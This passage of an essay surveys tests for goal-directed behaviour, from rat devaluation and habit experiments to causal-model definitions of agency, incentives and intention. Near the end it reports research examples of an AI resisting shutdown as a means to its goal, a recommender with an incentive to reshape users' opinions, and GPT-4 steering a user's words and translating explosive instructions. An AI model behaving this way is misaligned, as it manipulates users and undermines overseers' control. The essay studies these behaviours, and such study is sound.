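Wright's second condition was that the behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the goal. The second-order test gives that "because" a definite meaning. It also requires more than Wright did, because his condition concerns only the effect of the behaviour that occurred and the outcome rule also covers the alternatives.

Considering the alternatives helps identify the accidental loops. Suppose running had kept the runner alert to the time, and sitting on a bench would have made her lose track of it. She would have noticed that it was six and stopped running, but she would not have sat down on a bench. Similarly, if liquid water had held the rock crevice open and ice had let it close, that would not have made the ice melt.

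The scientist's broken hose is a harder case. Suppose a sound hose would release the gas and a broken one would not. The scientist would mend the break, the mended hose would leak, and the gas would knock him out. The laboratory ends up full of gas under both rules, just as if something had been seeking that result. Testing more rules shows that the result is accidental. If only a knotted hose released gas, nobody would tie the knot, so no gas would escape.

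The test also doesn't require Wright's first condition, so it applies to Reggie and his lottery ticket. If Reggie came to believe that whistling worked and chanting didn't, he would presumably whistle, which is good evidence that he chants in order to win.

### Whether "tries" makes the definition circular

Under the 2011 hypothesis, the agent *tries* to choose the action that gives the most of its goal. Trying to do something already means having a goal, so the hypothesis seems to assume what it is meant to explain. But without "tries" it would be too strict, because people often miss the best action. It would imply that the people who chose the worse pair of gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's study didn't want money.

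The exact version requires only that the choice shift towards more of G when the outcome rule changes. In the version from the comment beneath *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the more an observer can explain about an agent's decision from how some fact depends on it, the more that fact counts as a goal. Neither version uses the word "trying", and under both, an agent can have a goal to a greater or lesser degree. The comment's version is only a sketch. The commenter planned to set it out in two posts, but later judged a draft of the first to be no good and went to work on the mathematics.

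Without the word "tries", an agent can pass the test by accident. Suppose the news about the doors flusters the sign-follower and he opens the other door by mistake. He has changed doors because the outcome rule changed, and he is more likely to get food as a result, but he didn't do it to get food. This is the same problem as the climber's. The experimenter can guard against it by changing the arrangement repeatedly, perhaps adding a third door or a bell that the agent must ring first, because panic is unlikely to produce the right response every time. We can still imagine an accident that matched every change, so passing the test is strong evidence of a goal but not a definition of one.

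### Agents that act on their own information

Agents often consider how their actions affect their information, contrary to the hypothesis that they consider only the effects on their goals. For example, drivers wipe their windscreens to see the road, and a wary respondent in the disease study could have reworded the question for herself before answering.

The food-seeker might do something similar. Suppose that opening the unnamed door once, with the doors working normally, would make the sign correct in every later round. With *n* rounds to go, following the sign gives her 0.8*n* food on average. Improving the sign first gives her an average of 0.2 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of *n* − 0.8. The two totals are equal at four rounds, and with five or more she does better by improving the sign. Her choice now responds to her effect on the sign, but she values its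 accuracy only as a means of getting food. She would stop caring about it if it no longer affected how much food she got.

This is why the exact version checks for a response to *k* only while *f* stays the same, where *f* also counts food in later rounds. Causal-model versions of the test, such as the one in *Discovering Agents*, also vary one rule while holding the others fixed.

Sometimes an agent's goal is about the information it receives. In the discussion of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai imagined a robot that, unlike the original, chooses by consequences. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. Other commenters wondered whether altering its camera might serve such a robot just as well. That would achieve nothing if the robot wanted fewer blue things in the world,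 but if it wanted less blue in the picture, it could bounce the laser off a mirror into its own camera and never see blue again. As long as the robot considers only shots at blue objects, both goals lead it to fire at the same things. To tell the goals apart, an experimenter would have to make sure the robot knew it could also shoot the camera.

### Facts that no action can change

A woman may care very much whether her brother survived a shipwreck last night. Nothing she does now can affect whether he did, so the outcome rule gives the same result for every action, and there is no dependence for her choices to follow. The test therefore finds no goal. This is correct, because she isn't acting to bring about his survival, but it doesn't show that she is indifferent to it. Her concern may still affect what she does, for example by leading her to telephone the coastguard for news and book a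 flight if he is alive.

An observer could ask what she would have done with a radio if the ship had still been afloat. Even that kind of question is hard to ask about some concerns. For example, a man may hope that his great-grandparents were happy together, but it isn't clear what it would mean for their happiness to depend on what he does today. So the test can identify what agents act for, but not everything they care about.

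### The actual effect and the effect the agent expects

In the doors example, the experimenter told the agents about each change, so they had the true outcome rule in mind. One commenter in the robot discussion argued that an observer should use the true rule even when the agent is mistaken about it, and ask how the agent's action depends on the way the future actually depends on that action.

But the man with the glass of petrol would have drunk from it whether it held petrol or gin, so on this approach getting a gin and tonic would not be his goal. The commenter accepted results of this kind, and suggested describing a badly mistaken agent as pursuing something in a different world. It is simpler to make the same change as with Wright's conditions, and let *f* stand for the effects that the agent expects its actions to have.

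To test a person, it is usually enough to tell them that two doors have swapped contents. A rat has to find out by opening the doors, and by the time it has gone hungry often enough to change its choice, it may have learned only to turn the other way, and nothing about what is behind each door. A rat's switch after fifty trials without food is therefore much weaker evidence of a goal than a person's immediate switch.

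## Change the outcome or the action's effect and watch the behaviour

An experimenter can't tell a rat that the contents behind two doors have been swapped, or ask it what it was looking for. In the early 1980s, psychologists at Cambridge got around both problems by letting rats discover in one situation that a food had become unpleasant, then watching whether the rats still worked for that food in another.

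The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses it in order to get the food. The rat must press because it knows that pressing produces food, and its pressing must depend on how much it wants that food now. Behaviour that meets both criteria is goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. The criteria resemble the belief and the favourable attitude that make up a reason on Davidson's account.

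A little notation shows how to test each criterion. Let *u* be the value of a food pellet to the rat, p₁ the chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses, and p₀ the chance in any second in which it doesn't. What the rat gains by pressing is then

u × (p₁ − p₀),

less the effort. Suppose pressing raises the chance of a pellet from 0 to 5%. An experimenter can remove the gain by making the pellets worthless, so that *u* is zero or less. This is outcome devaluation. Or she can leave the pellets as they are and hand them out free in 5% of the seconds without a press, so that p₁ − p₀ is zero. This is contingency degradation. A rat that presses to get pellets should stop in either case, while one that presses merely because it sees the lever should carry on.

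Contingency degradation is a form of the second-order test because it changes the outcome rule, whereas devaluation changes only how much the outcome is worth.

### Food that makes rats ill

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some then ate pellets away from the lever and were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Others also had pellets and injections, but at separate times. After several rounds, the rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets ate fewer of them. They also pressed the lever less when they got back to it, although pressing had never made them ill. General effects of illness can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

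The lever delivered nothing during this test. If it had delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed, eaten one, disliked it and learned to press less, even if it had never pressed for the sake of pellets. The result would then be much weaker evidence that the rat had been pressing to get them. The rat had learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are nasty, but it had never pressed and then eaten a nasty pellet. If it presses less from the start of the test, it has presumably put the two facts together.

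Testing without reward, which psychologists call testing in extinction, also has a drawback. Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing. The test therefore has to be short, and researchers have to compare how much the groups press rather than treat a decline in pressing as evidence.

A contingency test is harder to run without reward, because the rat usually has to experience the new arrangement and may simply learn to press less, like the rat that switches doors after fifty hungry trials. Free pellets also fill the rat up, so *u* falls along with p₁ − p₀. An experimenter can address this second problem by using two levers that deliver different foods and making only one of the foods free. If the rat cuts back mainly on the lever for that food, a general loss of appetite can't be the whole explanation.

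### Chicks that chased their food away

One way to change an action's effect is to reverse it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, did this with hungry young chicks in a straight alley. A machine moved each chick's food cup in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. If the cup was 10 cm ahead and the chick walked 10 cm towards it, the cup ended up 20 cm ahead. If the chick instead walked 10 cm away, the cup reached the chick.

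For other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they had to walk towards it for twice the usual distance to reach it. In each condition, the machine moved only the cup for half of the chicks and everything they could see for the rest. There were four groups of ten chicks, and each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. A trial counted as a success if the chick reached the cup within a minute.

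| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

When Hershberger switched the machine off at the end, all four groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials. So the chicks could walk to a cup, even an odd, moving one, but failed when they had to walk away from it. Five of the ten chicks whose whole surroundings moved twice as far as they did never got beyond the easiest starting point, 7.6 cm from the food, and reached the cup in fewer than one in ten trials.

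The chicks still seem to have been after the food. When only the cup moved, a piece of shiny tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. These chicks learned to walk away from the cup to the tape, then turn and eat. All but one did this repeatedly from the farthest starting point, 53.3 cm away. But then they got worse because they began to turn too early. Once a chick had turned towards the cup, it always chased the cup away. Hershberger describes chicks that walked off, pecking at the wall as if it interested them, then suddenly turned and lunged at the cup.

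The chicks' behaviour is easiest to explain if they wanted the food and could vary some of the ways they tried to get it, but not how they approached something they were looking at. Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose what to approach but not the leg movements that take it there. He had predicted the result from William Powers's theory that organisms are control systems, which act to make what they perceive match what they intend. Reversing the effect of such a system's output makes it move away from its target, like the rewired thermostat.

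One of the chicks whose whole surroundings moved found a way round the problem. It faced the side wall and stepped sideways until the tape above the cup was straight in front of it, and only then lowered its head to eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, apparently by keeping its eyes off the cup. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did.

The same bird can therefore pass the second-order test for one behaviour and fail it for another. An observer who looked only at how chicks walk towards a cup would miss the goal the walking serves. Older animals might do better, since the chicks were only two weeks old when the experiment ended and had hardly walked anywhere else.

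### When practice replaces the goal

An action can also lose its connection with a goal. In 1982 Adams let rats make either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before making the pellets unpleasant. In the unrewarded test that followed, the rats with 100 presses pressed less, as in the 1981 experiment, but the rats with 500 kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted.

The usual explanation is that practice builds a habit, a direct link between a cue and a response. At first the rat presses because it expects a pellet, but after hundreds of rewarded presses the sight of the lever is enough to make it press.

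Habits are a problem for Millikan's version of Wright's account. The overtrained rats press because earlier presses led to pellets, so on her account they are still pressing for pellets. That reasonably describes what the habit is for, but it would lead an observer to expect the rats to stop pressing once they no longer want pellets, and they don't.

People seem to have many habits, so researchers expected to find the same change in them. Until 2018, only one published experiment had found it. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for M&Ms and Fritos over either one day or three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group adjusted less than the one-day group and kept pressing for that snack.

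In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported that all five of their attempts to produce such habits failed.

| People | What they worked for | Training compared | How one outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding shocks to the left or right wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
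| 72 | Avoiding loud noise in the left or right ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Coins worth points | 32 or 160 trials per picture, within the same people | Some coins now cost points |
| 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | One day or three, averaging about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | They ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | One day or three, averaging about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | They ate one snack until they wanted no more |

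In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the first, responses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other wrist. Extra training never reliably weakened this adjustment. The noise experiment came closest to showing such an effect, but people given 96 trials per signal adjusted as well as those given four.

The two snack experiments were attempts to repeat the 2009 study without the scanner. De Wit and colleagues learned from Tricomi that the instructions also differed. Their participants heard every day that they needn't keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, but participants in the original study heard this only on the first day. Tricomi's one-day group had therefore heard it just before the test, while her three-day group had heard it two days earlier. The three-day group may have forgotten the instruction rather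 than formed a habit, although de Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference in instructions was minor.

A larger attempt, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, also failed. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack task with more than 300 people in four laboratories and registered their main analysis in advance. More training did not make people significantly less sensitive to devaluation at any site. When they combined their results with those from the earlier snack experiments, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

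Pool and colleagues then looked for groups of people who behaved differently. Those who reported little emotional stress seemed to act on the snacks' value at first and out of habit after more practice, while highly stressed people seemed to act out of habit from the start. The researchers found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

People who look habitual after very little practice may simply still want the snack. *Habits Need Time* describes a version of the task that used money instead of food, because experimenters can make money worthless more completely than they can make someone tired of chocolate. Most participants adjusted their behaviour when the money lost its value, and extra training again made no difference. A reanalysis of earlier data found that the people who looked most habitual were those for whom the devaluation had worked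 least well. This makes early "habits" poor evidence for an effect of stress, though it doesn't rule one out.

Changing the kind of test has not solved the problem either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test in which responding prevents the reward, but it failed to detect habit induction (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports five pilot studies, with 177 people in all, in which participants practised on their phones instead of in the laboratory. People with more practice coped better with a second task at the same time, which suggests that their responses had become more automatic. But the tests of devaluation and flexibility gave no conclusive sign of a habit.

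### Habits that last half a second

Experiments that hurry people have had more success. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 study by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to respond very quickly, the group that had practised more pressed the old key more often, but the groups did equally well when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

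Practice may well build habits that people can override if they have a little time. The habit and the goal would then compete within a single response, and which one an observer sees would depend on when she measures it. Someone who presses the old key after 400 milliseconds but the right key after 900 was trying to press the right key even when she pressed the old one.

Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, found a similar pattern in a single session. Participants spent 200 or 600 trials learning which keys moved a figure through a maze. Then the figure changed colour, and two of the correct keys swapped places. In the test, the figure switched unpredictably between the two colours, and people had three seconds to press as many keys as they liked. Oh and Collins measured habit as how often people saw the new colour but pressed a key that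 was correct for the old one, minus how often they made the opposite mistake, corrected for random errors. Between half a second and one second after the start, this measure was 0.17 higher in the group with 600 trials than in the group with 200. In the last half-second the difference was 0.016, which could be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. Most of the early gap came from the 600-trial group making fewer mistakes with the old colour, perhaps only because they knew it better. Their extra mistakes with the new colour were too few to be reliable on their own. Oh and Collins excluded 70 of 143 people for inattention, failing to learn the new keys or pressing keys indiscriminately, and they excluded a larger share of the group with less training.

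*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found that time pressure had different effects in two tests, one that devalued an outcome and one that swapped the correct responses. One explanation is that devaluation requires a person to hold back a response, whereas a swap requires her to choose another one. "Habit" may therefore cover several kinds of inflexibility, and a person could show one without the others.

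### Reversing the rules of a game

A thought experiment in Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) separates goal from habit more cleanly. Two machines play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules, works through the possible moves and the opponent's best replies, and picks the move that leads to the best result. The other looks up the position in a table and plays the move listed there. If the table lists the moves the first machine would choose, the two play identically.

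Now suppose that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The searching player still plays perfectly, while the lookup table loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah concludes that only the searching player seems to be trying to win. He suggests that saying an agent has a goal is useful because it lets us predict what the agent will do in new circumstances.

The table is like the overtrained rat. Its moves were good for winning under the old rules, but they don't change when the rules do. A reader pointed out that somebody's goals must have shaped the table. Shah agreed, but replied that the machine using it need not have those goals, just as the blue-shooting robot lacked the goal of the department that built it.

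We can add a third machine, which searches as carefully as the first but has the goal of getting three in a row and stopping its opponent from doing so, whether or not that wins. Under the normal rules it plays like the others, because a row always wins. Under the reversed rules it loses, as the table does, so we can't tell the row-seeker from the table by reversing the rules alone. We can tell them apart by returning to the normal rules but putting each mark in the square opposite the one chosen. Once its search accounts for this change, the row-seeker chooses different squares and makes its rows as before, while the table's marks land in the wrong places.

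If winning and making a row always went together while a system was being trained, an observer can't tell from its performance in training which one it learned to pursue. The experimenter has to test it afterwards in situations where one happens without the other.

Simulated agents make such changes easier to control. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026), a simulated agent practised pressing a lever for between 1 and 40 sessions, after which the researchers changed the value of eating its food from 1 to −1. After 25 sessions, the agent still pressed less when the food was devalued. The researchers also ran a version in which they stopped all learning when training ended, so the agent couldn't learn anything new during the test. They then compared two runs of the same agent, one with devaluation and one without, instead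 of two groups of animals. Neither step is possible with rats. But the simulation shows only what one model of habits predicts, and real rats may not work that way.

### How the tests mislead

An agent may fail a test simply because it doesn't know about the change. If Shah's searching player had the old rules built in and nobody updated them, it would do as badly as the table, even though it was still trying to win. Similarly, Bennett's animal could get food by lying down and standing up three times, but it may not do so because it doesn't know that this would work.

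Uncertainty about an outcome can also make goal-directed behaviour look like habit. After the shock experiment, de Wit and colleagues asked people how sure they had been that the signal for the disconnected wrist no longer meant a shock. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two groups averaged about 86 and 83. If those ratings roughly correspond to probabilities, many people thought there was some chance of a shock, and pressing the pedal took almost no effort. Someone who presses just in case is acting to avoid a shock, but the test counts the press as a sign of habit. The coin experiment avoided this problem by making people pay for responses to worthless coins, but six of its 43 participants seem to have misunderstood the instructions. *Kicking the habit* (2018) used alternative tests on seemingly habitual behaviour and consistently found that people had knowledge of outcomes that could have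 guided it.

An agent may know what its action produces but not how much it would now value the result. Rats that learned to press for an unfamiliar food while full did not press more when tested hungry until they had eaten that food while hungry. An observer who tested them without that experience might wrongly conclude that they weren't pressing for food, when they just hadn't learned how good the food was when they were hungry.

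A habitual rat may refuse to eat a pellet that has lost its value and still press the lever that used to deliver pellets. This shows that the rat isn't pressing to get pellets now, but not that it has no goals about food. Failing the test also doesn't show that a habit is unusually strong, because the agent's ability to override it may be unusually weak. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of excessive habits. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control is the more likely explanation, partly because thousands of extra presses had so little effect on healthy people.

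Finally, one change can affect two possible goals at once. A rat that has eaten its fill of pellets may press less because it is tired of pellets or because it no longer wants any food, so many experimenters train animals with two foods and devalue only one. In the shock experiment, people could have passed by ignoring one side of the screen, without considering what each response would achieve. The later noise experiment therefore showed all the signals in the centre.

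Adams and Dickinson's pellets were both sweet and nourishing, and illness would make a rat avoid them whether it had been working for the sweetness or the nourishment. To find out which, an experimenter could offer a rat one lever that delivers something sweet without calories and another that delivers something nourishing but not sweet.

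## Separate final goals, means and side effects with a causal model

Nadia is staying at a hostel where guests can earn money by washing up or sweeping. Only one of the two chores pays each day, and a board shows which. Nadia does the chore on the board, earns £6 and spends £5 on supper, which is all she wants the money for.

The manager announces that the board will now name the chore that doesn't pay, so Nadia starts doing the chore it doesn't name. Her choice changed when the way money depends on it changed, so money passes the second-order test. That result is correct, because she does act to get money. But supper also passes, and the test doesn't show that she wants the money only for the sake of supper.

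To find that out, an observer has to change what the money leads to. If the hostel gives everyone a free supper, Nadia has no reason to care which chore pays, but a guest saving for a bicycle would still care. So supper is Nadia's final goal and money is a means to it. Washing up also leaves the kitchen floor wet, a side effect that she foresees but isn't trying to bring about. Causal models make these distinctions exact.

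### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. The proposal is close to the second-order test, but it includes a procedure for using experiments to determine which variables in a list are decisions, which are final goals and which are neither.

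Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The table shows how that chance changes if an experimenter moves the cheese, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

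| Arrangement | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the changes will go left after either change alone and right after both. A mouse that always ran right would do equally well at first, but badly in the two middle rows.

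Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's position depends on its choice, and the mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is. The mechanism for getting cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy.

Experimenters can intervene on a variable or on its mechanism. Picking the mouse up during one trial and putting it down on the left changes its position but gives it no opportunity to adapt. The mouse can learn to choose differently if the experimenters change the mechanism, for example by making the ice more slippery on every trial. Experimenters therefore need to intervene on mechanisms to identify goals.

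### Marking a final goal

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* has five steps.

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow between them. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions, including the mechanisms.
2. Pick out the arrows that run from one mechanism to another. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy means that the mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves.
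3. For each of these arrows, stop the variable at its start from affecting anything further, let the agent learn of this, and change that variable's mechanism again. Check that the agent still adapts.
4. Restore those effects, but stop the agent's own choice from affecting anything. Check that the agent no longer adapts.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a final goal and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and final goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

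If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice. Its position therefore fails the check in step 3 and was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is no later effect to cut off, and the mouse still adapts when the cheese moves.

Step 4 helps with the sign-follower who is so flustered by the news about the doors that he switches by accident, a case the second-order test left open. Suppose the experimenter announces the swap but adds that a machine will open one of the doors, whatever the subject does. A food-seeker has no reason to change her choice. The sign-follower is presumably just as flustered as before and switches again, which would show that his change had nothing to do with the food. We can still imagine someone who panics only when his choice matters, but that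 would be a stranger accident than the original.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies every decision and final goal. The most demanding assumption is that agents always do what is best for them, whatever the experimenter changes. Hershberger's chicks broke this assumption when they chased their food away. Another assumption is that agents who are indifferent between two policies don't switch between them for no reason. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

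The procedure also has known failures. It counts a person and a robot as one agent if they share the same final goal, and it can miss an agent that benefits only through how another agent's policy responds to its own.

The rewired thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent on this account. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The paper treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Such a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. After training, its policy usually stays fixed, so only the system and its training together adapt to a new environment.

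Some would attribute goals to the trained system itself. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone acts with an intention if they want an outcome, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, so a system that came to favour an action because it had led to reward might qualify, although the paper concedes that calling what it learned a belief may stretch the word too far. The overtrained rats are a reason for more caution, since they also came to favour an action because of its results, and kept doing it when they no longer wanted those results.

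### What an agent responds to and what it controls

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work in the opposite direction. They start from a known final goal and ask what an agent that pursued it perfectly would respond to, and what it would have reason to control.

Nadia's evening can be drawn with four variables:

- the chore on the board → the chore she does
- the chore on the board → her money
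- the chore she does → her money
- her money → supper

There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every best policy responds to it, meaning that some change in its value would change what the agent does. Under the original pay rule, every policy that reliably gets Nadia supper follows the board, so there is a response incentive on the board.

There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the agent's choice makes a difference to its final goal by way of that variable. To check for one, take a best policy and work out how much utility U the agent expects. Then give the variable X the value it would have had under some other action d, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the expected utility changes:

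E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

The inequality has to hold for every best policy. Suppose washing-up is the job on the board, Nadia washes up, and supper is worth 1. Sweeping would have earned her nothing, so we set her money to zero and change nothing else. She then gets no supper, and her utility falls to 0. There is therefore a control incentive on money but not on the board, because the job on the board would be the same if she swept.

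The table adds two more variables, the wet floor and the colour of the board.

| Variable | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Chore on the board | Yes | No: she can't change it |
| Money | No: it comes after her choice | Yes |
| Supper | No: it comes after her choice | Yes |
| Wet floor | No: it comes after her choice | No: it makes no difference to supper |
| Colour of the board | No: it says nothing about pay | No: she can't change it |

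The chore on the board and the colour of the board could both be incidental drivers, but only the chore gives Nadia a reason to respond. The wording in the disease study is like the colour. Someone who cared only about the expected number of survivors would be indifferent between the programmes, so following the wording and ignoring it would both be optimal policies. Such a person may respond to the wording, but has no response incentive to do so.

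An agent can also respond to something it never observes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university program that predicts applicants' grades. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school but not their race. In this imaginary population, race affects which school people attend, the school affects their grades, and gender affects neither. The best predictions therefore depend on race, through its effect on school, but not on gender. The program is not acting to affect anyone's race or gender.

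Their other example, a program that chooses posts for a user in order to get clicks, shows why the difference between responding and controlling matters. The posts may change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The program can therefore have a control incentive on the changed opinions, and might benefit from pushing the user towards views that make clicks more predictable. It has no control incentive on the user's original opinions, because it can't affect them, though it might get more clicks if it could choose them. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has "value of control". The term also fits what happened to the brother in the shipwreck, which his sister would change if she could.

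A diagram shows only which incentives are possible. A control incentive requires a route from the decision through the variable to the final goal, but the route may have no effect in a particular case, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A diagram can also leave out a route. Everitt and colleagues suggested removing the program's incentive to change opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. They warned that the predictions mustn't include the effect of changed opinions, but *Discovering Agents* points out that the diagram doesn't show whether they do. Such models usually learn from records of past users. If people reacted differently to posts, the records would differ, which would change the predictions and then the program's choice of posts. An arrow between mechanisms shows this dependence, but the original diagram had no mechanisms.

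### Guaranteeing the outcome

Incentives concern what a perfect agent would have reason to do. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask instead what a particular agent intended by the action it took. Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it too.

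Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. Suppose growth is worth 5 to her and the effort of watering costs 1.

- Watering gives her 5 − 1 = 4.
- Not watering gives her 0.
- Not watering, with growth guaranteed, gives her 5.

If we guarantee that the plants will grow, not watering them gives her 5, which is at least as much as the 4 she gets from watering, so she waters them in order to make them grow. Watering also leaves a puddle on the patio, which is worth nothing to her. If we guarantee the puddle instead, not watering still gives her 0, which is less than 4, so the puddle is a side effect.

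More generally, let π be the policy the agent followed, π′ an alternative, and Y the outcomes in question. The agent intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. That last condition prevents the puddle from counting as intended merely because someone guaranteed it along with the growth.

The surgeon is a harder case because the result is uncertain. Suppose the patient will certainly die without surgery and has a one in ten chance of surviving with it. If the surgeon values survival at 100 and operating at −1, operating has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9 and not operating has a value of 0. The surgeon operates and the patient dies. If we guarantee death without surgery in the nine cases out of ten where surgery fails, not operating still gives 0, which is less than 9, so the surgeon did not intend the death, despite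 expecting it. If we instead guarantee survival without surgery in the one case in ten where surgery works, not operating gives 10, which is more than 9, so the surgeon operated to save the patient.

This is why the definition has to deal with particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An earlier definition, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), started with the variables an agent intends to affect. But we can know that the surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives without knowing which result the surgeon wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added a rule that the intended result must be the best one possible.

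They also discuss the climber whose hands slipped. They argue that he had no other option by the time he let go, and that nobody acts intentionally when only one action is possible. That seems true of him, but an observer has to know that his hands slipped before drawing a model with only one option, so the model doesn't help the observer find out whether he let go intentionally.

The definition treats means as intended. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that needs beans to make coffee. Suppose it gains 10 points for the coffee and loses 2 for fetching beans and 1 for running the machine, for a total of 7. If it ran the machine without fetching beans, it would get no coffee and score −1. But if the beans were going to be in the machine anyway, it would score 9 without fetching them, which beats the 7 it gets by fetching them, so it intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, if it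 resists being switched off before the coffee is ready, it intends to stay on.

Cutting off an outcome's later effects therefore separates means from final goals, but guaranteeing the outcome doesn't. Together, the two checks distinguish final goals, means and side effects such as the grinder's noise.

| Outcome | Would another action be just as good if this were guaranteed? | Would the robot still pursue it if it led to nothing further? |
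|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Yes | Yes |
| Beans in the machine | Yes | No |
| Noise from the grinder | No | No: it never pursued it |

An outcome can also be both a means and a final goal. A guest who likes money for its own sake, but also needs it to buy supper, would still pursue it if supper became free.

The law sometimes holds people responsible for side effects as if they had intended them. Someone who blows up a plane to claim the insurance is a murderer even if the passengers' deaths were not part of the aim. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out this "indirect intent" because they want to explain why an agent acted rather than assign blame.

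### Trying the definition on learned systems

An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a version based on behaviour, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this version gives the same answers as the one based on utilities if the agent always does what is best for it and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

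They first applied it to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In ordinary training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later placed a coin directly in front of a trained agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when it had a coin in front of it. By this test, that agent did intend to get the coin.

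Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", as an agent would if "monkey"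 were a means to its goal.

The test went wrong in a last example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

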